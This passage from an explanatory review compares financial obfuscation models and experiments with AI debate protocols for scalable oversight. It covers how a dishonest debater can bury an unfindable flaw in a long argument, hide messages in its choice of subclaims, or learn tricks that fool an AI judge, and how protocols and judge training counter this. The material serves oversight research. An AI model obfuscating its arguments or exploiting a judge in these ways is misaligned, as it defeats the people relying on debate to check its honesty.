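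The harm also depends on how the product pays out. An all-or-nothing payment is an extreme design, and in more common CDOs the payment shrinks as defaults pass the limit. Suppose each product holds 100 loans and there are four times as many classes as products. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas of Arora and colleagues give these losses, where 1 is the loss from selling the loans one by one:

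| Payment when too many loans default | Random pools | Pools with a hidden trap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 2 |
| Reduced by the extra defaults | 0.04 | 0.2 |

With the gradual payment, even a trapped pool is better for buyers than no pool. Traps become dangerous again when a bank pools CDOs into another CDO. If both layers pay all or nothing, a trap can eliminate almost the whole payment, while bad loans in random pools cost almost nothing.

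Sellers could also build products that are harder to tamper with. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) shows that if sellers must build their products in a certain form, the placement of bad assets has only a slight effect on value. The designs use expander graphs, networks in which every small group of points links to many points outside it, so no dense cluster can form. A rule about form can thus protect buyers who could never find such a cluster themselves. Debate theorists have looked for a similar rule for arguments.

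### Writing out every step

One such rule is to require the whole argument in writing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version called doubly-efficient debate in 2024. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the protocol and its limits, describes three steps:

1. The first debater writes out all the work behind its answer. Where the work calls for human judgement, it predicts what a human would say.
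2. The second debater points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement. The first debater wins if the step is correct.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps students learn, and tells it to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear depends on human judgement, so the system has to predict what people would judge for each study. With 500 studies, people would have to make 500 judgements to check the work directly, but only one to settle a debate about it.

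The protocol is doubly efficient because it saves effort for both the judge and the debaters. The number of human judgements does not grow with the size of the problem. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem, by contrast, required both debaters to have unlimited computing power.

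Obfuscation fails here because every step is written out and a human can judge each one, so the honest debater can go through them all. The weakness is that the written argument may be very long. An AI system may have learned a quick way to an answer from its training data, and spelling this out in steps that a human can check might take as many steps as there are items in the data. The OpenAI team accepted the same limit for written arguments in 2020.

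Recursion would shorten the written argument. Suppose an AI system's argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a human can judge. Expanding every step would take a million steps. If the debaters expand only the disputed step, the first debater writes 2,000. But this makes obfuscated arguments possible again, because the first debater can fill the original 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can check and make just one of them false.

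The post considers a way to expose such a bluff. If the first debater claims to know that a huge number has no factors in various ranges, the second can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the first debater about the result. Because the second debater knows the answer, it can show that the copy doesn't. This works only if the second debater can create solved problems that look exactly like the disputed ones. For some puzzles built from cryptographic functions, creating a solved example is as hard as solving one. A commenter also objected that a copy that admits it doesn't know hasn't lied. The reply conceded that nobody had yet worked out how to treat the admission as evidence about the original problem.

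### Putting odds on the steps

Prover-estimator debate takes a different approach, in which the honest critic no longer needs to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in 2025. Three more researchers then found an error in the main theorem and joined them in correcting it. The July 2026 version has a prover, Alice, who answers a yes-or-no question, and an estimator, Bob, who only states probabilities:

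1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, which settles the main claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
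6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 3 to 5 for it.
7. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

To see why obfuscation no longer helps Alice, suppose she defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither player can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which one to challenge. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This agrees with his earlier view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 5. If she picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

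Bob is like a bookmaker who must quote odds on every step, while Alice can bet either way on any of them. She makes money only by spotting odds that are wrong, so she gains nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

Alice would do better if she knew which subclaim was false, as the bank knows which loans are bad. She could then bet on the other nine and gain 0.1 each time. To cover this case, the theorem assumes that Bob has more computing power than Alice and can consult her strategy as often as he needs, so he can work out which subclaims she would avoid. A buyer of CDOs cannot consult the bank's strategy in this way.

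The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can earn a certain minimum average payoff, whatever Bob does, as long as she knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument meets a condition called stability. It also shows that if Alice lies on some questions, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below that minimum, apart from a small error, whether or not her argument is stable. Developers could therefore judge whether training had worked from Alice's average payoff.

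The proof that Bob has such a strategy starts with Bob giving equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever Alice could run a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, the proof shifts them slightly in the right direction. No such test is left after a limited number of shifts, so the final strategy is not too complicated. But each shift requires knowing the true answers, so developers could not use this procedure to build Bob and would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

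Bob's strategy also becomes very expensive as the number of subclaims per round grows, because he has to consider every combination. If there are q subclaims, the bound on his computation includes the factor q × 2³ᵠ:

| Subclaims per round | Factor in the bound on Bob's computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 5 | 163,840 |
| 10 | About 11 billion |

Arguments therefore have to branch narrowly and use more rounds to compensate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how far this burden could be reduced.

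### Arguments that survive small doubts

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the main claim. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the subclaims' errors are correlated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies show a drug works. If 60 of 90 studies are favourable, Bob would have to overturn 15 of them to end the majority. If he says that a random 15 of the 60 are wrong, each has a one in four chance of being among them. He therefore has to cast 25% doubt on each favourable study to reject the conclusion outright, so ρ is 4. If he casts only 1% doubt on each, he can cast at most 4% doubt on the majority.

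If a proof has 90 steps, all of them necessary, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He then doubts each step by only about 1.1%, yet he rejects the conclusion completely. Here ρ is 90, so 1% doubt about each step allows up to 90% doubt about the conclusion.

The protocol needs stability to stop a dishonest Bob from doing this to a true claim. In the proof, Alice can bet on any step, but she wins very little because Bob's probability for each one is only 1.1 points too low. In the drug example, Bob's probability must be at least 25 points too low for at least one favourable study, and Alice can pick that study.

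The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round. With a ρ of 4 and four rounds, the opening reward is 1/256, and the stakes in the rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob assigns a true answer a probability of zero, he gains 1/256 by denying Alice her opening reward. He then loses at least 1/64 on average, however gradually he moves back towards the truth, because the human judge decides the last subclaim, when the stakes are highest. A smaller ρ also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, a Bob who guesses in an ordinary recursive debate finds the flaw once in a million debates. Prover-estimator debate with a ρ of 4 needs on the order of 4,000 debates to give a useful training signal.

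The stability condition excludes many correct arguments. Suppose an honest argument in the physics debates needed all of its 30 or so steps. Bob could then reject the conclusion by doubting each step by 3.3%, which is less than the debaters' largest disagreement over a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. Their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Alice needs only one stable way to split up the claim, but sometimes she may be unable to find one.

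This does not rule out every complex argument, since a long one with many independent pieces of evidence can pass. An honest bank has no similar way to avoid the suspicion of buyers who fear a trap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest asking debaters for proofs that a computer can check when the claims are mathematical, and using prover-estimator debate for less exact claims. For code, Alice could supply many tests, so that doubts about any one test would matter less.

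It is unclear how much debate adds when an argument is stable, because a judge could find out whether most of the 90 studies are favourable by reading a random sample. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) runs into the same problem. It tests a protocol in which the judge can return a single prover to an earlier state and ask it a different question, and it relies on a similar robustness assumption. Its experiments use majority votes, which the paper acknowledges a judge could estimate by sampling, without a prover. Prover-estimator debate has a clearer advantage when a human can't assess a single study without breaking it down further, because sampling would then mean checking every branch below each sampled study.

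### A first attempt to train it

Training may not find the best strategies, even when a theorem describes them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the game on the QuALITY benchmark, which asks multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Both players started from the same model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and the researchers also tried versions with three and eight billion. They replaced the human judge with larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and took a majority vote over several checks.

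They updated the estimator every training round to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. This schedule follows the theory, in which Bob should be close to his best reply whenever Alice changes her strategy.

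Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and its probabilities did not improve steadily. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's, so Guan and Hou think an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%.

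Guan and Hou summarise this in their abstract as agents converging on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. The measurements support the claim about conveying no information better than the one about exploitation, since a prover that barely changes has not learned to exploit anything. They also say that the failure was not merely due to insufficient scale, which is hard to establish from these runs. The one-billion-parameter model's prover received only about 20 updates in up to 100 training rounds, and the eight-billion-parameter model needed four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 rounds. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations.

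We can learn little about obfuscation from the experiment, because Guan and Hou did not measure it and their debates were too short for the deep arguments in which it arises. Their subclaims also drifted away from the main claim, so the stability condition had no clear meaning. Guan and Hou do show that two parts of the theory are hard to reproduce in ordinary language, namely an estimator with accurate probabilities and a prover that can split a claim into relevant parts. They suggest working on these separately, and testing with deliberately hidden flaws only after both players can learn.

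### What the protocol leaves out

In the holiday debate of Irving and colleagues, Bob could reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In prover-estimator debate, he can only lower a probability, without telling the judge why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this loss of argument and counterargument as a shortcoming and hope that later protocols will restore it. That could be difficult, because their protocol defeats obfuscation by letting Bob doubt a claim without giving a reason.

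Their guarantees also apply on average over many questions. The payoffs push the players towards correct answers, but the judge may still reward the wrong one in a particular debate. The guarantees don't cover a human judge who consistently makes the same mistake, or debaters who hide messages in their choice of subclaims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises the related concern that debaters can reveal information they shouldn't while arguing honestly and within the rules.

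It is also uncertain whether stability is necessary or only makes the proof work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* studies the same condition, which matches an older computer science measure called fractional block sensitivity. The paper proposes a protocol that it calls instance-optimal, meaning that the resources it uses adapt to the difficulty of each question.

These gaps matter for the safety case that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs would combine theorems about debate with evidence from training to argue that a system is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer their protocol as a contribution to the theoretical part, and write that the sketch has "a lot more holes to fill". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points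 out that getting from success in debate to honesty also requires assumptions about training and deployment. One is that training brings the players close to equilibrium, which did not happen in Guan and Hou's runs.

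## Models in which buyers learn and sellers respond

A buyer who overpays this year may hear of a cheaper offer next year, and an AI judge that falls for a trick may learn to recognise it. In the models of obfuscation covered so far, buyers cannot learn from one purchase to the next. Carlin and Manso (2010), in *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, let buyers learn over time and ask how often a seller should make buyers' knowledge out of date.

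In Carlin and Manso's model, a seller offers a range of mutual funds, which pool buyers' money and invest it for a fee. At any time, one fund is the best deal, and expert buyers always pick it. Ordinary buyers pick at random until they learn which fund it is, and then keep picking it until the seller changes the range. Suppose the seller has a cheap fund and an expensive one, and ordinary buyers are gradually moving to the cheap one. The seller can then do what Carlin and Manso call a refresh, adding a third fund with low fees and slowly raising the fees on the old cheap fund. The experts soon move again, but the ordinary buyers have to start learning from scratch.

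### When a refresh pays

The seller earns more from uninformed buyers than from informed ones, but each refresh has a fixed cost. After every refresh the seller faces the same problem as before, so its best plan is to refresh at equal intervals.

An example, which ignores interest, shows how the seller chooses the interval between refreshes. Suppose ordinary buyers would together pay an extra $160 a month if none of them knew which fund was best. Each month, half of those who are still uninformed learn this before they pay. The seller's extra profit is then $80 in the first month after a refresh, $40 in the second, $20 in the third and so on. A refresh costs $60.

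| Months between refreshes | Extra profit between refreshes | Left after the $60 cost | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $20 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $120 | $60 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $140 | $80 | $26.67 |
| 4 | $150 | $90 | $22.50 |

The seller should refresh every two months. By the third month, buyers have learned enough that the seller would make only $20, which is less than the $30 monthly average it can get by starting again. More generally, the seller should compare what it has earned since the last refresh with what it would have earned if every month had been as profitable as the next one will be, and refresh once the difference covers the cost. After two months it has earned $120, compared with $40 at the third month's profit. The $80 difference is more than the $60 cost, so it should refresh. After one month the difference is only $40, so it should wait.

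The seller refreshes more often if uninformed buyers become more profitable or if refreshing becomes cheaper. It would never refresh if a refresh cost more than $160, the total extra profit it could collect before everyone learned. A larger audience also leads to more frequent refreshes, because the cost of a refresh doesn't depend on the number of buyers. Carlin and Manso therefore expect funds that track the S&P 500 share index to change more often than precious metals funds. They also expect more changes where fees vary more between similar funds, but knew of no test of that prediction.

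### Why a little education can add waste

Learning faster does not always discourage the seller. With the other numbers unchanged, the interval depends on the share of uninformed buyers who learn each month:

| Uninformed buyers who learn each month | Months between refreshes | Seller's spending on refreshes per month | Extra paid by buyers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never refreshes | $0 | $160 |
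| 2% | 6 | $10 | $149 |
| 10% | 3 | $20 | $130 |
| 25% | 2 | $30 | $105 |
| 50% | 2 | $30 | $60 |
| 70% | 3 | $20 | $22 |
| 75% | Never refreshes | $0 | Falls to zero |

If buyers never learn, the seller has no reason to pay for a refresh. If they learn very quickly, a refresh confuses them too briefly to cover its cost. If they learn at a moderate speed, the seller pays for refreshes to keep them confused.

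Carlin and Manso at first count only the seller's spending on refreshes as a loss to society, because higher fees just move money from buyers to the seller. By that measure, an education programme that raises the learning rate from 2% to 10% a month doubles the loss. They suggest that when buyers learn slowly, making learning harder might be better for society.

But buyers in the example still gain from the programme, since they pay an extra $130 a month instead of $149. If interest is ignored, faster learning always lowers the average extra payment in the model, even when the seller refreshes more often. The case against a little education is stronger when it includes the effort buyers spend on becoming experts and the losses of those who find the market too confusing and stay out, both of which Carlin and Manso also consider.

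The effect of education also depends on how buyers learn. In one version of the model, they learn alone, for example by reading financial magazines. If *x* is the share of informed buyers and λ is the speed of learning, *x* grows at the rate λ(1 − *x*). In another version, uninformed buyers learn only by meeting informed ones, so *x* grows at the rate λ*x*(1 − *x*), which is close to zero when almost nobody is informed.

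In Carlin and Manso's own illustration, the seller earns 10 a year if all buyers are informed and 15 if none are, a refresh costs 1 and the interest rate is 3%. An uninformed buyer who learns alone takes a year on average, and one who learns from others meets another buyer once a year on average. Solving their equations gives these intervals:

| Experts among all buyers | Years between refreshes if buyers learn alone | Years between refreshes if buyers learn from one another |
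|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.1 |

When buyers learn alone, training more experts always makes the seller refresh less often, because fewer people are left to confuse. When buyers learn from one another, the first few experts make the seller refresh more often, because they spread what they know. In that case, raising the share of experts from 1% to 30% halves the time between refreshes.

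### Whether more sellers help

In the version with several sellers, each seller offers many poor funds and a few excellent ones that only informed buyers will find. Competition drives the profit from informed buyers to zero, but uninformed buyers still choose a seller at random, so each seller gets an equal share of them.

Suppose the $160 market has two sellers, and half of the uninformed buyers again learn each month. Each seller's extra profit is now $40 in the first month, then $20, $10 and $5. Each does best to refresh every four months, instead of every two as a single seller would, so total spending on refreshes is still $30 a month. With three sellers, the most each could collect after a refresh is $53, which doesn't cover the $60 cost, so none refreshes. Carlin and Manso acknowledge that more competition may not reduce total spending on refreshes until it stops them altogether.

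This contradicts several of the earlier models. In Carlin's 2009 model, more sellers tend to add complexity, and Spiegler's sellers likewise offer more extreme terms as their number grows. Chioveanu's version of Carlin's model shows how large the difference can be. If confusion rises in proportion to the number of complex prices, her assumptions imply the chances in the last column:

| Sellers | Months between refreshes, each costing $60 | Chance that a seller's price is complex, if complexity is free |
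|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | Never refreshes | 58% |
| 10 | Never refreshes | 77% |

Obfuscation falls as sellers are added in Carlin and Manso's model because the cost of confusing buyers is fixed. A new rival takes some of a seller's uninformed buyers without reducing that cost. If the cost were instead proportional to the seller's market share, it would shrink along with the number of uninformed buyers, and the interval would be the same for any number of sellers.

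Free complexity alone does not explain why obfuscation rises with competition in the other models. In Carlin's and Chioveanu's models, each seller charges all buyers the same price, so it must choose between competing for informed buyers and profiting from confused ones. With more rivals, a seller is less likely to be the cheapest, so profiting from confused buyers becomes more attractive. Carlin and Manso's sellers avoid this choice because they can offer good funds to informed buyers and poor funds to confused ones. Chioveanu and Zhou's sellers turn to complicated formats for a different reason. Only two formats are available, so a third seller has to share one with a rival and can no longer confuse buyers just by being different from everyone else.

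A monopolist adds no delay in Ellison and Wolitzky's model, but in Carlin and Manso's it refreshes more often than competing sellers do, to keep buyers from finding the best of its own funds.

Carlin and Manso note that obfuscation might instead rise with competition if having more sellers made it harder to learn about the market. Chioveanu and Zhou cite evidence that S&P index funds became more expensive on average between 1995 and 1999 as the market became less concentrated. This fits their own model better than Carlin and Manso's, although it concerns prices, not how often sellers changed their funds.

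### A receiver with little memory

Learning can also go wrong when the learner can't remember everything it has seen. In *Asymmetric Rationality*, Liu and Miao (2025) study a receiver who wants to choose the correct one of two actions, H and L. A sender knows which is correct but always wants the receiver to choose H. In each period, the sender decides whether to produce another piece of evidence, and it cannot fake or hide the result. When the sender stops, the receiver acts on its current belief.

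The receiver has only a few memory states, such as "leaning towards L", "undecided" and "leaning towards H". Before any evidence arrives, it commits to a protocol, a set of rules for how each piece of evidence moves it between states and which action it would take in each.

Suppose actions H and L are equally likely to be correct, and each piece of evidence points to the correct one 70% of the time. A receiver with three boxes might move one box towards whichever action each new piece of evidence supports, for as long as evidence arrives. The sender can exploit this by producing evidence until the receiver leans towards H and then stopping. Even when L is correct, enough evidence for H eventually turns up, so the receiver always chooses H and is right only half the time.

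The receiver can do better by making two of the boxes final decisions and choosing L if the sender stops before the receiver reaches either. The sender then gains nothing by stopping early. With three boxes, the first piece of evidence decides the outcome, and the receiver is right 70% of the time. Liu and Miao prove that no protocol with the same memory beats the best one of this kind. With four boxes, the receiver can get as close as it likes to 84%, and with five, to 93%. If the evidence came from a neutral source, four boxes would be enough for 93%, so protection against the sender takes exactly one extra box.

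With five boxes, a receiver that waits until one side is two pieces of evidence ahead is right 84% of the time. It can do better by usually staying where it is when it is one step from a final decision and more supporting evidence arrives. If it commits one time in ten in that position, it is right 91% of the time, and the more rarely it commits, the closer it gets to 93%.

The receiver ignores free evidence once it has decided, and two receivers with the same protocol and evidence can reach opposite decisions. Liu and Miao argue that both behaviours, though they can look irrational, can be sensible responses to a biased sender.

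A debate judge might borrow the idea by fixing in advance when a debate ends and rejecting the proposer's answer if the proposer stops before making its case. A judge who listens for as long as the proposer wants to talk is easier to wear down. The comparison is loose because Liu and Miao's model has no critic, and its sender controls only how much evidence appears, while a debater also chooses what to say.

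### How often to update a judge

Neither paper discusses how to train an AI judge, so applying them to judge training is an inference. Liu and Miao's receiver stops learning about one question, but it could still improve its protocol for the next. Carlin and Manso's model is closer to this kind of learning across questions.

A frozen judge model, which developers do not update while they train the debaters, resembles buyers who never learn. Once a debater finds a trick that works, it has no reason to change tactics, and the trick causes as many wrong verdicts at the end of training as at the start. Stable behaviour during training would therefore not show that the judge is reliable.

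If developers do update the judge, the debaters may replace old tricks with new ones. Suppose a new trick would give a debater 160 undeserved wins per training round if the judge learned nothing, and finding one takes as much effort as winning 60 debates. The earlier table then applies, with training rounds in place of months. A judge that corrects 10% of its remaining errors each round will face a new trick every three rounds. If it corrects about 73% or more, no new trick is worth the effort of finding it.

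Under this model, it therefore seems best to update the judge soon after a new trick appears, with enough training to remove most of the trick's effect. Moderate updates, such as correcting a quarter to a half of the remaining errors each round, would make debaters change tactics most often. They would still be better than a frozen judge, because undeserved victories in the table fall with every increase in learning. Developers care more about wrong verdicts than about the debaters' wasted effort, so Carlin and Manso's warning about small amounts of education matters less here.

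Developers could also make new tricks harder to find by training the judge on many variations of each known trick, so that a small change in wording would not fool it again. In the example, if the judge corrects half of its errors each round, raising the cost of a new trick from 60 to more than 160 would stop the changes.

This schedule assumes that somebody can tell the judge which verdicts were wrong. Ordinary buyers can eventually find out which fund was best, but developers can correct a judge only on questions they know the answer to. Even a judge who learns that an obfuscated argument was wrong may not learn where the flaw was. Debaters also may not consider whether a trick is worthwhile, as a seller would, because training reinforces whatever wins. They could keep using a trick for some time after it stops being worthwhile, or find a new one by chance with almost no effort.

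## Experiments and market data on buyers facing complexity

In Carlin and Manso's model, buyers eventually find the best fund if the seller does not change the range of funds. People in experiments learn less reliably. In two laboratory studies, many participants kept misjudging complex offers through 30 rounds of the same task, although they saw their results after every round.

In a laboratory, researchers decide what each product is worth, so they can tell a buyer's mistake from an unusual taste. They can also change one feature at a time to see its effect. But the buyers and sellers are mostly young people playing for small sums. Data from real markets show what sellers do when their income depends on it, but researchers rarely know what each buyer wanted.

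### Sellers who choose how complex to be

Kalayci and Potters (2011), in *Buyer confusion and market prices*, set up small markets with two sellers and two buyers. Each product has a quality, usually close to 80 points and always between 60 and 100, and a buyer earns the quality minus the price. Sellers can't change the quality, but they can spread it over one to five attributes at no cost. The buyer has to multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results within 15 seconds. An example from the experiment shows why this is hard:

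| | Good A | Good B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute with weight 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribute with weight 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Attribute with weight 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Attribute with weight 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Attribute with weight 1 | 36 | 73 |
| Price | 50 | 45 |

Good B is easy to value at 73 points, and it leaves the buyer 28 points after paying. Good A is worth 86 points and leaves the buyer 36, but few people could work that out in 15 seconds.

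After the first five rounds, buyers still made the wrong choice about 30% of the time. They were about 35 percentage points more likely to choose wrongly if at least one seller used more than one attribute. Further attributes hardly raised the error rate. Sellers used 2.6 attributes on average.

To test whether confusion raised prices, Kalayci and Potters ran the same markets with a computer that always bought the better offer. Sellers facing people earned about 12 points more per round than sellers facing the computer. Prices rose with the number of attributes only when the buyers were people, so sellers were not simply using complexity to signal each other to keep prices high.

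Each market had as many buyers as sellers, so each buyer also paid about 12 points more per round. Buyers' wrong choices cost them only about 6% of what the best offer would have earned them, or at most about 6 points, since no product was worth more than 100. The higher prices therefore cost buyers at least about twice as much as their mistakes did. Confused buyers raised prices even for buyers who did every sum correctly, whereas informed buyers lower prices for everyone in Anderson and Renault's example.

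The seller of the better product was only about 6 percentage points less likely to use more than one attribute than its rival, and this difference was only weakly significant. Kalayci and Potters explain why with a simple model in which buyers misjudge the difference between two offers by a random amount. Suppose one product is worth 30 points more than the other, production is free, and each seller can add up to 20 points of possible error in either direction. The model then gives these results per buyer:

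| Who adds complexity | Better seller's price | Better seller's profit | Weaker seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only the weaker seller | 30 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 50 | 31.25 | 11.25 |

The seller with the better product would do well in a market without complexity. But once its rival has confused the buyers, the better seller earns more by adding to the confusion and raising its price. It would keep its own product simple only if the confusion its rival could cause were small compared with the difference in quality.

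Complexity was therefore weak evidence of a bad product. Sellers used more than one attribute about 65% of the time overall. If the rates were 62% for the better product and 68% for the worse one, seeing a complex product should lower a buyer's estimated chance that it was the better one from 50% to about 48%.

These results come from 48 students, of whom 16 faced the computer. The buyers also worked under severe time pressure, so the 30% error rate is weak evidence of how often people go wrong when they can take an evening to compare phone contracts. The comparison with the computer is more informative because it shows that inexperienced sellers will raise prices when buyers are easy to confuse.

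*Putting on a tight leash and levelling playing field* (Gu and Wenzel, 2015) tested how sellers respond when obfuscation becomes less effective. The experiment used computer buyers, with more of them becoming naive when sellers obfuscated, and made one seller more prominent than the other. When Gu and Wenzel limited the effect of obfuscation, less prominent sellers could respond by obfuscating more, but buyers still gained overall. Sellers in Carlin and Manso's model respond similarly when buyers learn slightly faster. Because Gu and Wenzel programmed the buyers' confusion, their experiment shows how sellers respond to it but not how easily people become confused.

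### Readers who trust their own sums

Kalayci and Potters did not tell buyers what sellers stood to gain from extra attributes, so the buyers had little reason to ask why a product was complicated, as Grossman's sceptical buyer would. People in Jin and colleagues' main experiment had ample opportunity to reason this way. The 294 participants played 30 rounds at a Harvard Business School laboratory and switched at random between the roles of sender and receiver.

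In each round, the sender sees a secret number from 1 to 10 and chooses how many whole numbers, from one to 20, a report will contain. A computer then fills the report with whole numbers that add up to the secret number. The receiver has a minute to guess the secret number from the report. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, while senders earn more for high ones. Everyone knows these rules, and after each round both players learn the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

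Senders can't lie, and a one-number report is free and perfectly clear. Grossman's argument therefore predicts that every sender with a number above 1 will send a one-number report. Instead, the average report contained almost ten numbers. More than 72% of senders with a 1 or 2 chose a report of at least 15 numbers, and more than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 chose five or fewer. Among senders with a 3 through 8, about a third chose at least 15 numbers, even in the later rounds.

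Complexity was a much stronger bad sign here than in Kalayci and Potters's markets. If a receiver thinks the secret number is equally likely to be one of the two lowest or one of the two highest, a report of 15 or more numbers should lower their estimate of the chance that it is one of the two highest from 50% to less than 28%. The two experiments differ because a seller with a good product can charge more when buyers are confused, but a sender with a high number gains nothing from a confused receiver.

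On average, receivers did not lower their guesses enough after long reports about low and middle numbers, so senders gained from obfuscating. Repeated feedback did not correct this mistake, although earlier experiments found that it does teach receivers to distrust senders who say nothing. Learning to distrust long reports seems harder because they do contain the truth.

Jin and colleagues considered two explanations, naivety about why senders wrote long reports and overconfidence in arithmetic. After the last round, they asked participants to guess the average number behind long reports, and 12.6% guessed too high, which suggests that these participants were naive. Some participants also took a test with four sums of 20 numbers each, and 33.8% of them thought they had got more answers right than they had.

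Overconfidence can mislead even a receiver who knows that long reports usually hide low numbers. Suppose only 3% of long reports hide a 7, and a receiver adds one up and gets 7. If the receiver's sums are right 60% of the time, and errors are spread evenly over the other numbers, there is a 29% chance that the hidden number is 7. A receiver who believes they are right 90% of the time would put the chance at 71%.

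Jin and colleagues fitted a model to the data to explain why receivers guessed too high at middle numbers. The model did not reproduce this mistake when it assumed correct reasoning, or when they added the measured share of naive receivers. It did once they also added overconfidence at the level found in the test. The estimate is rough because participants had no financial reason to answer the questions about beliefs carefully. Still, the result suggests that warning a judge in an AI debate about long arguments may not be enough. The judge may agree with the warning in general but accept a particular argument because it believes it has checked every step.

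### AI buyers who see every fee

Language models can read a long contract in seconds. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* tests whether these tricks still work on them, using a simulated market for subscriptions. Two sellers state every fee openly, including monthly charges, usage rates, free allowances, credits for heavy users and set-up costs. Each seller adds a markup of 0, 4 or 8 units a month. It also chooses whether to state its terms plainly, reorder the clauses, or present the same terms using annual figures and prices per 100 units that the buyer has to convert. The buyer knows how much it will use and what each service is worth, and can decline both offers.

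The main results are for Qwen3-8B, a small language model with eight billion parameters. The experiment compared four versions of the buyer. Two simply read the contracts, with different limits on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model could use for reasoning. The third wrote an arithmetic expression for the total cost of each contract, and ordinary software did the calculation and made the choice. The fourth received the correct totals and made its own choice. Each version made 7,776 decisions, covering all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices in 48 scenarios, with the offers in both orders.

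No sellers took part in the experiment. It instead worked out how each seller's profit would depend on both sellers' choices, and found the combinations of choices from which neither would want to deviate. The last two columns show the combination that was worst for the buyer:

| Buyer | Chose the best option, all offers weighted equally | Buyer's gain once sellers respond | Sellers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
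| Reads, up to 256 tokens | 33% | −31.0 | 89.8 |
| Reads, up to 1,024 tokens | 58% | −1.1 | 53.3 |
| Writes sums for a calculator | 84% | 32.9 | 49.4 |
| Receives the correct totals | 69% | 53.1 | 34.9 |

The calculator buyer made most of its mistakes when turning a contract into a sum. About 14% of its answers were unusable and counted as declining both offers, and another 6% had valid sums that led to the wrong choice. In one scenario, the contracts cost 166.8 and 288, but the model left out some fees and calculated 129 and 162. It chose a service that left it 60 units better off, when the other would have left it 121.2 better off. The buyer with the correct totals made a different mistake, buying a service that cost more than it was worth in 25% of decisions, compared with 4% for the calculator buyer.

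The calculator buyer was more accurate and lost less per decision when all offers counted equally. It did worse once sellers responded because its remaining mistakes were more useful to them. Suppose one seller adds a markup of 4 and reorders its clauses. If the other seller also adds 4, it earns 17.7 from the calculator buyer by stating its terms plainly and 28.2 by reordering them. If it then dropped its markup to zero, it would earn only 20.4. By contrast, a seller with plain terms facing the buyer with the correct totals raised its profit from 31.9 to 34.2 by dropping its markup from 4 to zero.

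The experiment also separated the effect of the buyer's choices from the effect of the sellers' response. It worked out the sellers' choices from 32 scenarios, then let both buyers face them in the other 16:

| Offers that sellers would make to | Calculator buyer's gain | Gain of the buyer with correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator buyer | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| The buyer with correct totals | 49.8 | 52.0 |

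The two buyers did about equally well when they faced the same offers. Nearly all the difference between them came from the better offers sellers would make to a buyer who knew the totals.

The same could happen to a judge in AI debate. A developer might test two judges on a fixed set of debates and choose the more accurate one. The debaters would then train against this judge, and might learn to produce the debates it gets wrong. If its errors are easy to trigger, it could end up less accurate than the judge the developer rejected.

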